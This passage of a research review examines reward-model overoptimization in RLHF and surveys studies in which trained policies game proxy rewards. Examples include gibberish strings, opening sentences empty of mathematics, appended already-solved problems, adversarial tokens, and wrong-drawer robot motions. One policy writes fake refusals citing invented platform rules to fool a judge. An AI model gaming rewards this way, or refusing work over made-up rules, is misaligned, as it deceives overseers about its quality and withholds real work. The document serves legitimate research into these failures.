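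Gao and colleagues did not check how improbable the winning outputs were under the proxy's training data, how many edits separated them from ordinary answers, or whether the proxy also overrated similar answers. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated the divergence from n alone, so the result would be the same whatever the winning outputs were. Beirami and colleagues later showed when that calculation is reliable. At 60,000 draws, their result guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no single answer has a probability above about one in 70 billion, and short answers to simple questions can easily be more likely than that.

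The training comparisons also came from the policy's own answers. The 90,000 comparisons contain 180,000 answers, of which about 180 would rank in the top thousandth for their prompts by proxy score. The typical winner of best-of-1,000 therefore belongs to a group that was rare but present in the training data.

Gao and colleagues print one set of the answers that a proxy scored highest, using a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top answer among 10 draws was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 draws, it was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. At 30,000 draws, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. One riddle shows little about the average, but these are ordinary wrong answers in fluent English. They look neither like extreme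 values of some feature nor like small edits to a good answer. The attribution to extremal Goodhart is an inference from the shape of the curve, and confirming it would require examining the outputs.

### The predicted gain from retraining

Developers often collect new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to estimate how much this helps. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds. If α and β stay the same in each round, and the distances add up, then the gold score at the end is

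$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. It doesn't reduce the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart, which is part of α. At the distance where the gold score would peak in a single round, the score without retraining is βd, so k rounds multiply it by 1 + log k, which is 1.7 for two rounds, 2.1 for three and 2.4 for four. The formula can't hold for very large k, because each round would be so short that it falls in the range where the law fails.

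Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a policy of 410 million. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once divergence exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, though some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, consistent with roughly logarithmic growth.

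The details fit the formula less well. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original state each time. With restarts, the distances don't accumulate across rounds, and the gain comes from a better reward model, which the formula excludes by keeping α and β constant. Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula describes, but it did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that had already overoptimized often could not recover, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold score never rose above zero. However, the experiments didn't fairly test short rounds, because each round ran for 6,000 training steps, long enough to go well past the peak.

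Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores during training. The two first became more alike, as the policy's outputs came to resemble the newly labeled ones. They diverged again as the policy moved further, fastest in the first round. This supports the off-distribution account more directly than anything in the 2022 experiments, because it links the error to where the training data lies. But it compares only scores, so the texts could still have contained adversarial examples that the policy reached only after moving past the labeled outputs.

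### Replications with newer models

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons made no difference, while one pass over four times as many helped considerably. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a law and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They assumed normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ and proved that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats, using M comparisons, can improve the average true reward by at most

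$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term explains why gold scores initially rise in proportion to d. As in the wordiness example, a shift of δ standard deviations takes δ²/2 nats, so K nats buy at most √(2K). The second term is a ceiling set by the data, since a policy can't select for differences that nobody has labeled.

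Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 draws, but did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. The highest gold score grew almost exactly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. Under either fit, more data brings sharply diminishing returns. For example, √log M grows by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

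Their theory explains why the gold score rises and then levels off, but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy gives an average score to any answer the data give no information about, so extra optimization neither raises nor lowers the gold score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must rate some answers higher than the data justify, and both descriptions of overoptimization already assume that it does.

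*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with reinforcement learning on current open models. The gold model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the proxies were language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their proxy. By the end of training, the gold model's scores had fallen sharply for every policy trained on a proxy that scored answers directly. Larger proxies delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, similar to how β varied with proxy size in 2022. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

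The result for policy size has been confirmed less clearly. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using proxies that compare two stories and a 32-billion-parameter gold model. When a 4-billion-parameter proxy reasoned in writing before each verdict, the gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and that of a 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320. Smaller policies were still close to their best when training stopped around step 460. Larger policies seem to have exploited the proxy faster, but Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. With proxies that gave a verdict directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

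A looser replication replaced the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

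The weaker judge had not learned from the stronger one's labels, so some of the gap between them may simply be disagreement. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant disagreement would shift one curve relative to the other but couldn't make them move in opposite directions. They also found that late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Such templates satisfy general criteria like "well-organized" on any question, and the policy keeps adding more of them, so they are closer to padding than to precise adversarial edits.

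### When the gold model is fooled too

Liu and colleagues also trained proxies that reason before scoring. They first trained the proxies to imitate the gold model's written reasoning, then refined them with reinforcement learning. Policies trained on these proxies also received very high scores from the gold model, which would usually count as a success.

The answers were worthless. When prompted for an essay on habits that lead to success, one policy generated a refusal claiming that platform rules prohibited it from writing text of any kind, followed by an invented rule to that effect and a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the policy's outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. Rewriting the gold model's instructions to warn against this strategy did not help. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy beat the reference model about 90% of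 the time in creative writing.

Gold-standard experiments miss any error that the proxy shares with the gold model. Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial images fool a second network. If adversarial text likewise fools both reward models, these experiments will count its inflated score as true reward. The measured drops in gold reward may therefore understate both the damage from overoptimization and the share of it caused by adversarial examples.

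The fake refusals have features of both descriptions. They are nothing like ordinary answers to the prompts, so they are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. But the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. This suggests that the policy had found a specific trick, like the isolated pocket in the earlier example, since a gradual drift along a feature such as length would more likely show up from the start. Appending the self-praise to an ordinary answer and measuring the change in score would show whether the trick also works close to normal text.

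Raychev and colleagues' results on reasoning appear to contradict Liu and colleagues', but the two studies used different kinds of gold model. Raychev and colleagues' gold model answered directly. Their reasoning proxies agreed with it more often on held-out pairs of stories than proxies that answered directly, yet produced policies with lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Liu and colleagues' gold model reasoned before answering, and their reasoning proxies lost their advantage when they had not learned from its reasoning. In both studies, the proxies that judged in the same manner as the gold model looked better by its standard.

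Raychev and colleagues mention shared preferences as a possible explanation but have not tested it. They did have a different, larger model compare outputs from the two kinds of policy, and it chose those from policies trained on direct-answer proxies in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories such a policy wrote when its gold rating was highest began with the same line.

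## Deliberate attacks compared with ordinary training

The experiments with gold reward models measured how far true reward fell, but few examined the texts responsible. In attack studies, researchers search for inputs that a reward model badly overrates and compare their scores with those of ordinary answers. A successful attack proves that an error exists, but not that a policy would find it in ordinary training, because an attacker can choose where the search starts, remove the KL penalty and try inputs that a policy would never write.

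### A search that starts outside natural language

Zhang, Huo and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to find gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The algorithm used only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients. Unusually, a fixed table replaced every token of an answer with another token before the reward model scored it. This turned even fluent answers into nonsense, so the search began with text that a policy writing English would almost never produce.

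They tried two such tables. One shuffled the vocabulary at random, and the other came from reading one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary. They attacked two reward models from the same series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The average scores were:

| Input | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
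|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Attack with shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |
| Attack with mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 16.86 |

The low scores for random tokens show only that these reward models don't overrate everything unfamiliar, since the gibberish is off-distribution too.

The training record contains a second, more informative baseline. Before training, answers passed through the shuffled vocabulary kept some of the structure of real language, because a common word always turns into the same odd token and recurs throughout the text. They scored −18.15 on average, well below random tokens, so repetitive nonsense is not enough to earn a high score either. Even so, about 1% of these answers already outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, which may have given training something to reinforce.

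The high scores also depended on length. For the attack with mismatched vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues truncated the strings at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each version. The shortest versions scored below zero. The average was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, then jumped above 30 at the full 2,048, which is not the pattern a bias toward long answers would suggest. Training had rewarded only complete answers, so it did not optimize the shorter versions to score well. Truncating a string also removes its ending. Removing 256 tokens from the middle instead would show whether the length or the ending matters.

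Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty. The penalty would probably have prevented this result in a policy that wrote the strings directly. The string that Kwa and colleagues optimized had a KL divergence of about 10 nats per token. At that rate, 2,048 tokens of gibberish would add about 20,000 nats, and a gain of 26 points over a good answer would outweigh the penalty only if its coefficient β were below about 0.0013. The real divergence is probably lower, since a language model can predict repeated fragments more easily than random ones.

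### The same reward model in ordinary training

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained policies against the same Llama-based reward model. They were testing a remedy, but their baseline runs show what ordinary training does with a reward model that has such large errors. The settings were close to those of the attack. One baseline used GRPO with 64 prompts per step, 8 answers per prompt and, for an 8-billion-parameter policy, the same learning rate. The main differences were that the reward model received the policy's words unchanged, the policy's objective included a KL penalty, and answers were limited to 512 tokens.

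Training improved these policies. A language-model judge preferred the larger policy's answers to a reference model's 32.6% of the time after training, up from 22.6% before, which would be very unlikely if the policy were writing gibberish. Its answers also became 17% longer. A 3-billion-parameter policy improved by a similar amount on this measure, while its answers grew by 36% and its score on a second benchmark fell from 6.4 to 6.3.

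The two studies differ in several ways, and the 512-token limit alone might exclude strings whose scores jump only near 2,048 tokens. Still, a reward model can evidently overrate some strings by an enormous margin even though training against it improves the policy for a while. The little drift that occurred was toward longer answers, as in the Reddit experiments.

Huang and colleagues also describe a failed training run. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so the policy kept apologizing and training collapsed. They give no scores for this case, so it is unclear how much an apology raised the score, or whether it also raised the score of a good answer. If it did, a few apologetic words were an adversarial example in the narrow sense. If the score rose only once an answer consisted of little else, the extremal description fits better.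 The policy probably didn't have to search far, because chat models apologize often, especially when they refuse a request.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues sorted a policy's answers to 100 prompts by hand, with eight exploits of the reward model and eight normal answers per prompt. They then compared how a language model represented these answers internally. On a scale where identical representations score 1, the average similarity was 0.67 among exploits, 0.75 among normal answers and 0.45 between the two groups. The exploits therefore formed a recognizable group, as expected from off-distribution search. But people had picked them out because they looked wrong, and would have missed any exploit that resembled a normal answer.

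### Whether a policy can produce the input

Some AI safety researchers anticipated that attacks on classifiers might make reward models look more vulnerable than they are. Someone attacking an image classifier can submit any pixels, but an agent that learns from a reward model has to produce a misleading input through its own actions, and its environment may not allow this. A robot, for example, can't add a precise pattern of noise to the images from its camera. These researchers still expected that an agent might be able to produce misleading inputs in a complex enough environment.

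A language model policy can write any string, so the environment puts almost no limit on what it can submit to the reward model. But training can reinforce only what the policy has already written, so it is unlikely to find exploits that the policy has a very low probability of writing.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much this matters. Their rewards came from language models acting as judges, which compare an answer to a math problem with the correct one and accept or reject it. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a stray symbol or an opening phrase with nothing after it. For each of 14 worthless patterns, the researchers measured the fraction p of the starting policy's answers that showed it and the fraction a of problems on which the judge accepted it. With N answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded instances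 per step, which they call exposure, is

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,a$$

The runs used 256 answers per step. Suppose one pattern appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while another appears in 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Their exposures, meaning the expected number of accepted answers per step, are about 3.1 and 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept an answer with the second.

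The results fitted this account closely. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it the one the judge accepted most often. The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

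Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless patterns to get these results, because the untouched policy had produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. They did this by replacing some examples in an earlier stage of training with the patterns. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps, although the judge would have accepted one of the patterns on about 90% of problems. Even if the judge had accepted every pattern every time, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 rewards per step. The patterns that took hold had first collected at least 234 rewards each. Collecting that many at the control runs' rate would take about 8,000 steps, though reinforcement along the way would shorten this. None of these runs had a KL penalty, so only the rarity of the patterns prevented exploitation.

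Exploitation also depended on how hard the problems were. GRPO measures each reward relative to the others in its group. In groups of eight, if the judge accepts a fraction q of the answers, each accepted answer receives an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

When the judge accepts one answer in eight, the accepted answer's advantage is about 2.5. When it accepts seven in eight, each accepted answer's advantage is about 0.35. On easy problems, many correct answers are rewarded alongside a worthless one, while on hard problems the worthless answer may be the only one rewarded. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, a pattern took hold only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse.

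These findings support the earlier theoretical point that which errors training can reach depends more on the starting policy than on how close the errors are to ordinary text. The patterns Lyu and colleagues used replace the whole answer rather than slightly editing a good one, yet policies still quickly learned the common patterns but not the rare ones.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, make a similar distinction using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of a million means that each token has a typical probability of one in a million. Gradient-based attacks on language models produce strings with perplexities between 10⁶ and 10⁸, and Li and colleagues say that a real policy would never sample them. They searched only among short strings that the judge itself might write, with perplexities of up to about 100. Even at a perplexity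 of 10, a particular string of seven tokens appears only about once in ten million attempts.

Two static tests measured how often the strings fooled the judges. In the first, a string replaced the whole answer, and at least one string in the collection fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. In the second, the strings were added to the end of a wrong solution, which is closer to an adversarial example in the narrow sense. The average success rate in this test was at most 23% for judges from the Qwen and Gemma families and 58% for the most vulnerable judge.

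Li and colleagues then trained policies against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge without showing the policies any of the strings. As a collection, the strings had fooled this judge on every question in the static test with replaced answers. Five of ten training runs ended up exploiting the judge on one set of math problems, and three of ten did so on an easier set. The runs in each group differed only in their random seeds, so it seems to have been chance which policies found an exploit. This fits an isolated weakness in the judge better than a steady drift, which should appear in nearly every run.

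Ordinary training can also find an exploit before any attacker does. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with a collapsed training run, in which the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence from the starting policy surged. The researchers then tried similar phrases and symbols as attacks on other judges and found the same weakness.

### Process reward models under three kinds of pressure

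A process reward model scores each step of reasoning instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested such models with fixed edits, optimized tokens and ordinary reinforcement learning, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison of deliberate attacks with ordinary training. They used two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, all of which score solutions to math problems from 0 to 1. The Skywork models estimate the probability that a solution will succeed, and the score for the last step is used as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, and the lowest step score is used instead.

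For the fixed edits, GPT-4o rewrote solutions in eight ways, and the two 7-billion-parameter models' scores were compared before and after. Rephrasing a solution, reordering it within a step, or making it longer or shorter lowered the average score by no more than 0.04. These models therefore showed little of the preference for length found in the Reddit reward model. Edits that made a solution wrong had less consistent effects. Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered Qwen's average score by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's by 0.78 and Skywork's by 0.15. Deleting the question lowered Qwen's by only 0.07. The results of pairing a solution with an unrelated question are harder to interpret, because the discussion describes Skywork as the stricter model but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

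GPT-4o didn't choose the fixed edits to raise the score, so, like random noise added to a photograph, they show how the reward model scores a typical nearby text rather than how close the nearest bad error is. To look for such errors, Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for tokens that raised the average score of eight flawed solutions. They added the tokens after each solution for Skywork and before it for Qwen.

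| Process reward model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

On the smaller Skywork model, the 100 tokens also raised the average score of eight solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model was much more resistant. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a larger model spreads information more widely internally, so simply adding tokens affects it less.

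The fall in Qwen's scores shows that the search failed, but not that the model has no such errors. Inserting any tokens seems to have lowered the scores, and the search recovered only part of the loss. Tiwari and colleagues think the scoring rule is responsible, because only the lowest step score counts and raising one step's score may lower another's. Eight solutions is also a small sample, and Qwen gave the first eight an average of 0.658 before the attack and the eight used for the second test only 0.287.

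Ordinary training reversed this apparent ranking. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, once against the smaller Skywork model and once against Qwen. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one opening sentence with no mathematics in it, which left the reward model no mistakes to penalize. The token search had to keep the flawed solution in place, so it could not have found this exploit.

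With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Tiwari and colleagues summarize their training results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the first figure comes from the Qwen run and the second mainly from the Skywork run. The policy could solve almost none of the problems before training, so low accuracy doesn't show that training destroyed an ability. The low accuracy does match the condition under which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation, when correct answers are too rare to compete with exploits.

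To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, they had its solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The starting policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording was therefore

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} \approx 43\%$$

Rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores for ordinary solutions by only 0.02, so the trained policy's solutions depended on their exact wording far more than ordinary ones do. This is partly what one would expect of adversarial examples. But more than half of the gain survived rephrasing, and that part need not reflect better reasoning. An elaborate layout or a large number of steps would also survive rephrasing, and Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed.

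The attack and the training run may have exploited the same weakness in the smaller Skywork model. The optimized tokens were mostly formatting and the connecting words of mathematical argument, so both seem to have raised the score by imitating the look of reasoning. If so, attacks can help predict which weaknesses training will exploit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides some independent support, reporting that policies had more difficulty exploiting reward models trained on attacks.

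The fixed edits may have been a better guide to Qwen's failure than the gradient search. A reward model whose score hardly changes when the question is removed is likely to give high scores to answers that ignore the question, as the opening sentence did. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a comparable failure in a process reward model that writes out its verdicts. The policy attempted the assigned problem, failed, and then added a different problem that it had already solved. The reward model gave the whole answer the maximum reward of 1.0, while accuracy on standard tests fell to nearly zero. The whole answer was readable, and the added solution would have been acceptable as a response to its own problem.

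### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Robots provide a stricter test of reachability because a robot can influence a reward model only by moving things. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model, Robometer, estimated the probability that each attempt had succeeded from eight camera frames. The simulator recorded which drawer had actually moved, which provided an exact measure of the true outcome.

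The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper one in 14.1%. Training against the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The reward model therefore caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. When Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a physical robot arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

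Neither the success rate nor the usual check on the reward model would have revealed this. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognize. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies starting probabilities by e^(r/β), explains why both outcomes increased. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Treating every attempt as if it had the average score for its outcome, and setting β to 0.5, gives

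$$\text{success: } 17\% \to 30\%, \qquad \text{wrong drawer: } 14\% \to 23\%, \qquad \text{other failures: } 69\% \to 47\%$$

This is close to what happened. It requires neither extreme inputs nor a preference for the wrong drawer over the right one. The useless attempts scored so badly that training replaced them with anything that looked like progress. In one variant with stronger optimization, the wrong-drawer attempts came to dominate and the success rate fell, as in ordinary overoptimization.

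Luo and colleagues also used the formula to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. They predicted that training against Robometer would increase decoy stacking in only one of three arrangements. Decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

This exploit fits neither description well. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one in seven attempts, so optimization didn't have to find unusual behavior, and policies trained against Robometer moved about as far in KL divergence as policies that didn't develop the problem. Such attempts could still have been rare in Robometer's training data, which Luo and colleagues did not check. The error also wasn't fragile. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher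 scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores seem to have depended on whether a drawer was opened, but not on which one. That is an ordinary error on a common kind of input, like the errors in Maxwell's example of two classifiers, and training made it more frequent by selection alone.

### The four questions applied to each case

We can now apply the four diagnostic questions from the discussion of the two descriptions to each exploit. Many cells in the table are empty because none of these studies was designed to answer them.

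| Exploit | Far from ordinary inputs? | Do random inputs equally far away score high? | Does a small change remove the error? | Do separately trained models share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, clearly, though no one measured its probability | No | Not tested; cutting the last eighth removed most of the excess score | Not tested; separate attacks worked on two models |
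| Optimized tokens, smaller Skywork model (Tiwari and colleagues) | A normal flawed solution with 100 tokens added; probability not measured | No, random tokens scored lower | No, the score stayed high under small changes | Not tested; a separate search gained little on the larger version |
| Trained policy, smaller Skywork model (Tiwari and colleagues) | Not measured; the text was readable | Not tested | Partly; rephrasing removed 43% of the gain | Not tested |
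| Trained policy, Qwen model (Tiwari and colleagues) | Normal as an opening, odd as a whole answer; probability not measured | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wrong drawer (Luo and colleagues) | No for the starting policy; not measured for the reward model's data | Not tested | Not tested; showing the other drawers unmoved lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.19 | Yes, a second reward model had the same effect |
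| Apologies (Huang and colleagues) | Not measured | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Researchers who ran deliberate attacks compared their results with random inputs, while those who studied trained policies did not. For the optimized inputs, the results of that comparison matched what the adversarial description predicts. But the gibberish is far from ordinary text, and the optimized tokens were not fragile. Tiwari and colleagues found that the region of high scores around the 100 optimized tokens was about twice as large as the one around random tokens. A policy can reach an error in steps more easily if the error survives small changes than if it depends on an exact string.

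The exploits found in training mostly consist of familiar material, such as an opening sentence, an apology or a drawer that really opened. They are wrong because they are out of place, which a measure based on the words or images alone may not detect. The Qwen policy's sentence, for example, would be unremarkable at the start of a full solution. To tell whether it is off-distribution, one would have to compare it with other complete answers to the same question.

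Most of the missing tests would be easy to run. The add-and-remove test suggested earlier for the Reddit summarizer's pleas would also work for apologies, and scoring the same texts with a second reward model would show whether it makes the same error. The random comparison is harder to design for readable exploits, because random tokens are much farther from ordinary text than an apology is. A fairer control would add a different sentence that is just as long and just as out of place.

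## Remedies that keep the policy near familiar data

If a policy exploits a reward model by moving away from the model's training data, the obvious remedies are to penalize the policy for moving away, lower the score where the model's predictions seem uncertain, or collect new labels on the policy's latest outputs. All three help, though not always for the reason the off-distribution explanation suggests.

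### Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

Developers can limit how far a policy moves by ending the training run sooner, so a KL penalty is worth adding only if it leads to a higher true reward than stopping at the best point without one.

Whether the penalty offers anything beyond early stopping depends on the exploit. Suppose a summarizer can become more accurate or more wordy. Under the starting policy, the two features are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score rises by a points per standard deviation of accuracy and w points per standard deviation of wordiness. With penalty weight β, the best policy shifts average accuracy by a/β and average wordiness by w/β. Lowering β increases both shifts but leaves their ratio unchanged. Gradient ascent on the two averages without a penalty moves in the same direction, so stopping it early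 can produce any policy that the penalty could.

A penalty can, however, keep the policy mostly out of a rare pocket of overrated summaries. In the earlier example, the best policy at β = 4 puts only 2% of its probability there. An unpenalized run that finds the pocket will move there entirely, and stopping before that happens gives up whatever the policy still had to learn. A penalty should therefore raise the best attainable true reward mainly when the exploit is improbable under the starting policy. Against a steady drift, it should do no better than early stopping.

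The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues (2022) found that a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at a given divergence. They compared the effect to early stopping and warned that the result might depend on their training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) eliminated overoptimization of a single reward model with a penalty coefficient of 0.2, but this significantly lowered the final gold score.

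Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a clearer benefit from a KL penalty. They trained policies of three sizes to follow instructions, using GPT-4.1 nano both to label the reward model's comparisons and to judge the results. Every method used early stopping based on the win rate during training. Adding the penalty raised the share of comparisons in which the 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers from 44.2% to 52.8%. The share rose from 21.7% to 27.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and from 12.8% to 16.9% for the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The penalty therefore helped beyond the effect of early stopping, although it may have done so by making training steadier rather than by keeping the policy out of particular exploits.

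The same researchers trained policies on grade-school math problems with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded the policy's response from 1 to 5. The table shows percent accuracy on new problems. The last column shows results with a penalty on the size of the training gradient, discussed below.

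| Reward and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger policy solved 37.5% of the problems before training, but training it against the judge without a penalty destroyed nearly all of that ability. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies exploit the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. Policies trained with the rule had much less to exploit, and the KL penalty was useless or harmful because it also held back real learning.

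This helps to explain why some developers have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs that succeeded without one, but these runs taught models to reason, where rules can often check the answer, so they provide little evidence about learned reward models. The paper's more general objection is that a policy confined to a smaller region is still maximizing a mistaken score. Theory shows that when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, even a very small region can contain a policy with an enormous score and no gain in true reward.

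### Near the starting policy or near the data?

Keeping a policy close to the starting policy keeps it close to the reward model's training data only if the starting policy wrote the answers that labelers compared. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the starting policy generally did not write them.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the starting policy wrote both answers in every training comparison, and a strong enough penalty stopped overoptimization. Liu and colleagues, whose policies learned to write fake refusals, trained their reward models on answers from various other models. They tried penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 and saw similar exploitation each time, with no measurable gain in gold score. The off-distribution description predicts this difference. But the two groups also used different training algorithms and score scales,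 so Liu and colleagues' strongest penalty may have had less effect than the 0.2 that Coste and colleagues needed.

A variant of the penalty gives more direct evidence that distance from the start is a poor guide. With reference resets, training periodically replaces the policy from which the penalty measures divergence with the current one, so the policy can keep moving. If training reaches the best penalized policy π₁ before the first reset and the best policy π₂ before the second, then

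$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

After i such intervals, the result is the same as with a single penalty of strength β/i, so in theory resets should have no advantage over a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, resets raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched them. Resets also raised the win rates of two of the other three policies by 8 and 16 points and made practically no difference to the third.

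During training, the researchers regularly had the gold model label fresh pairs of the policy's summaries and checked how well the reward model predicted the labels. After each reset, the score rose quickly and then leveled off. With further training, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. The reward model could therefore become more accurate as the policy moved further from its starting point, which wouldn't happen if errors depended on distance alone.

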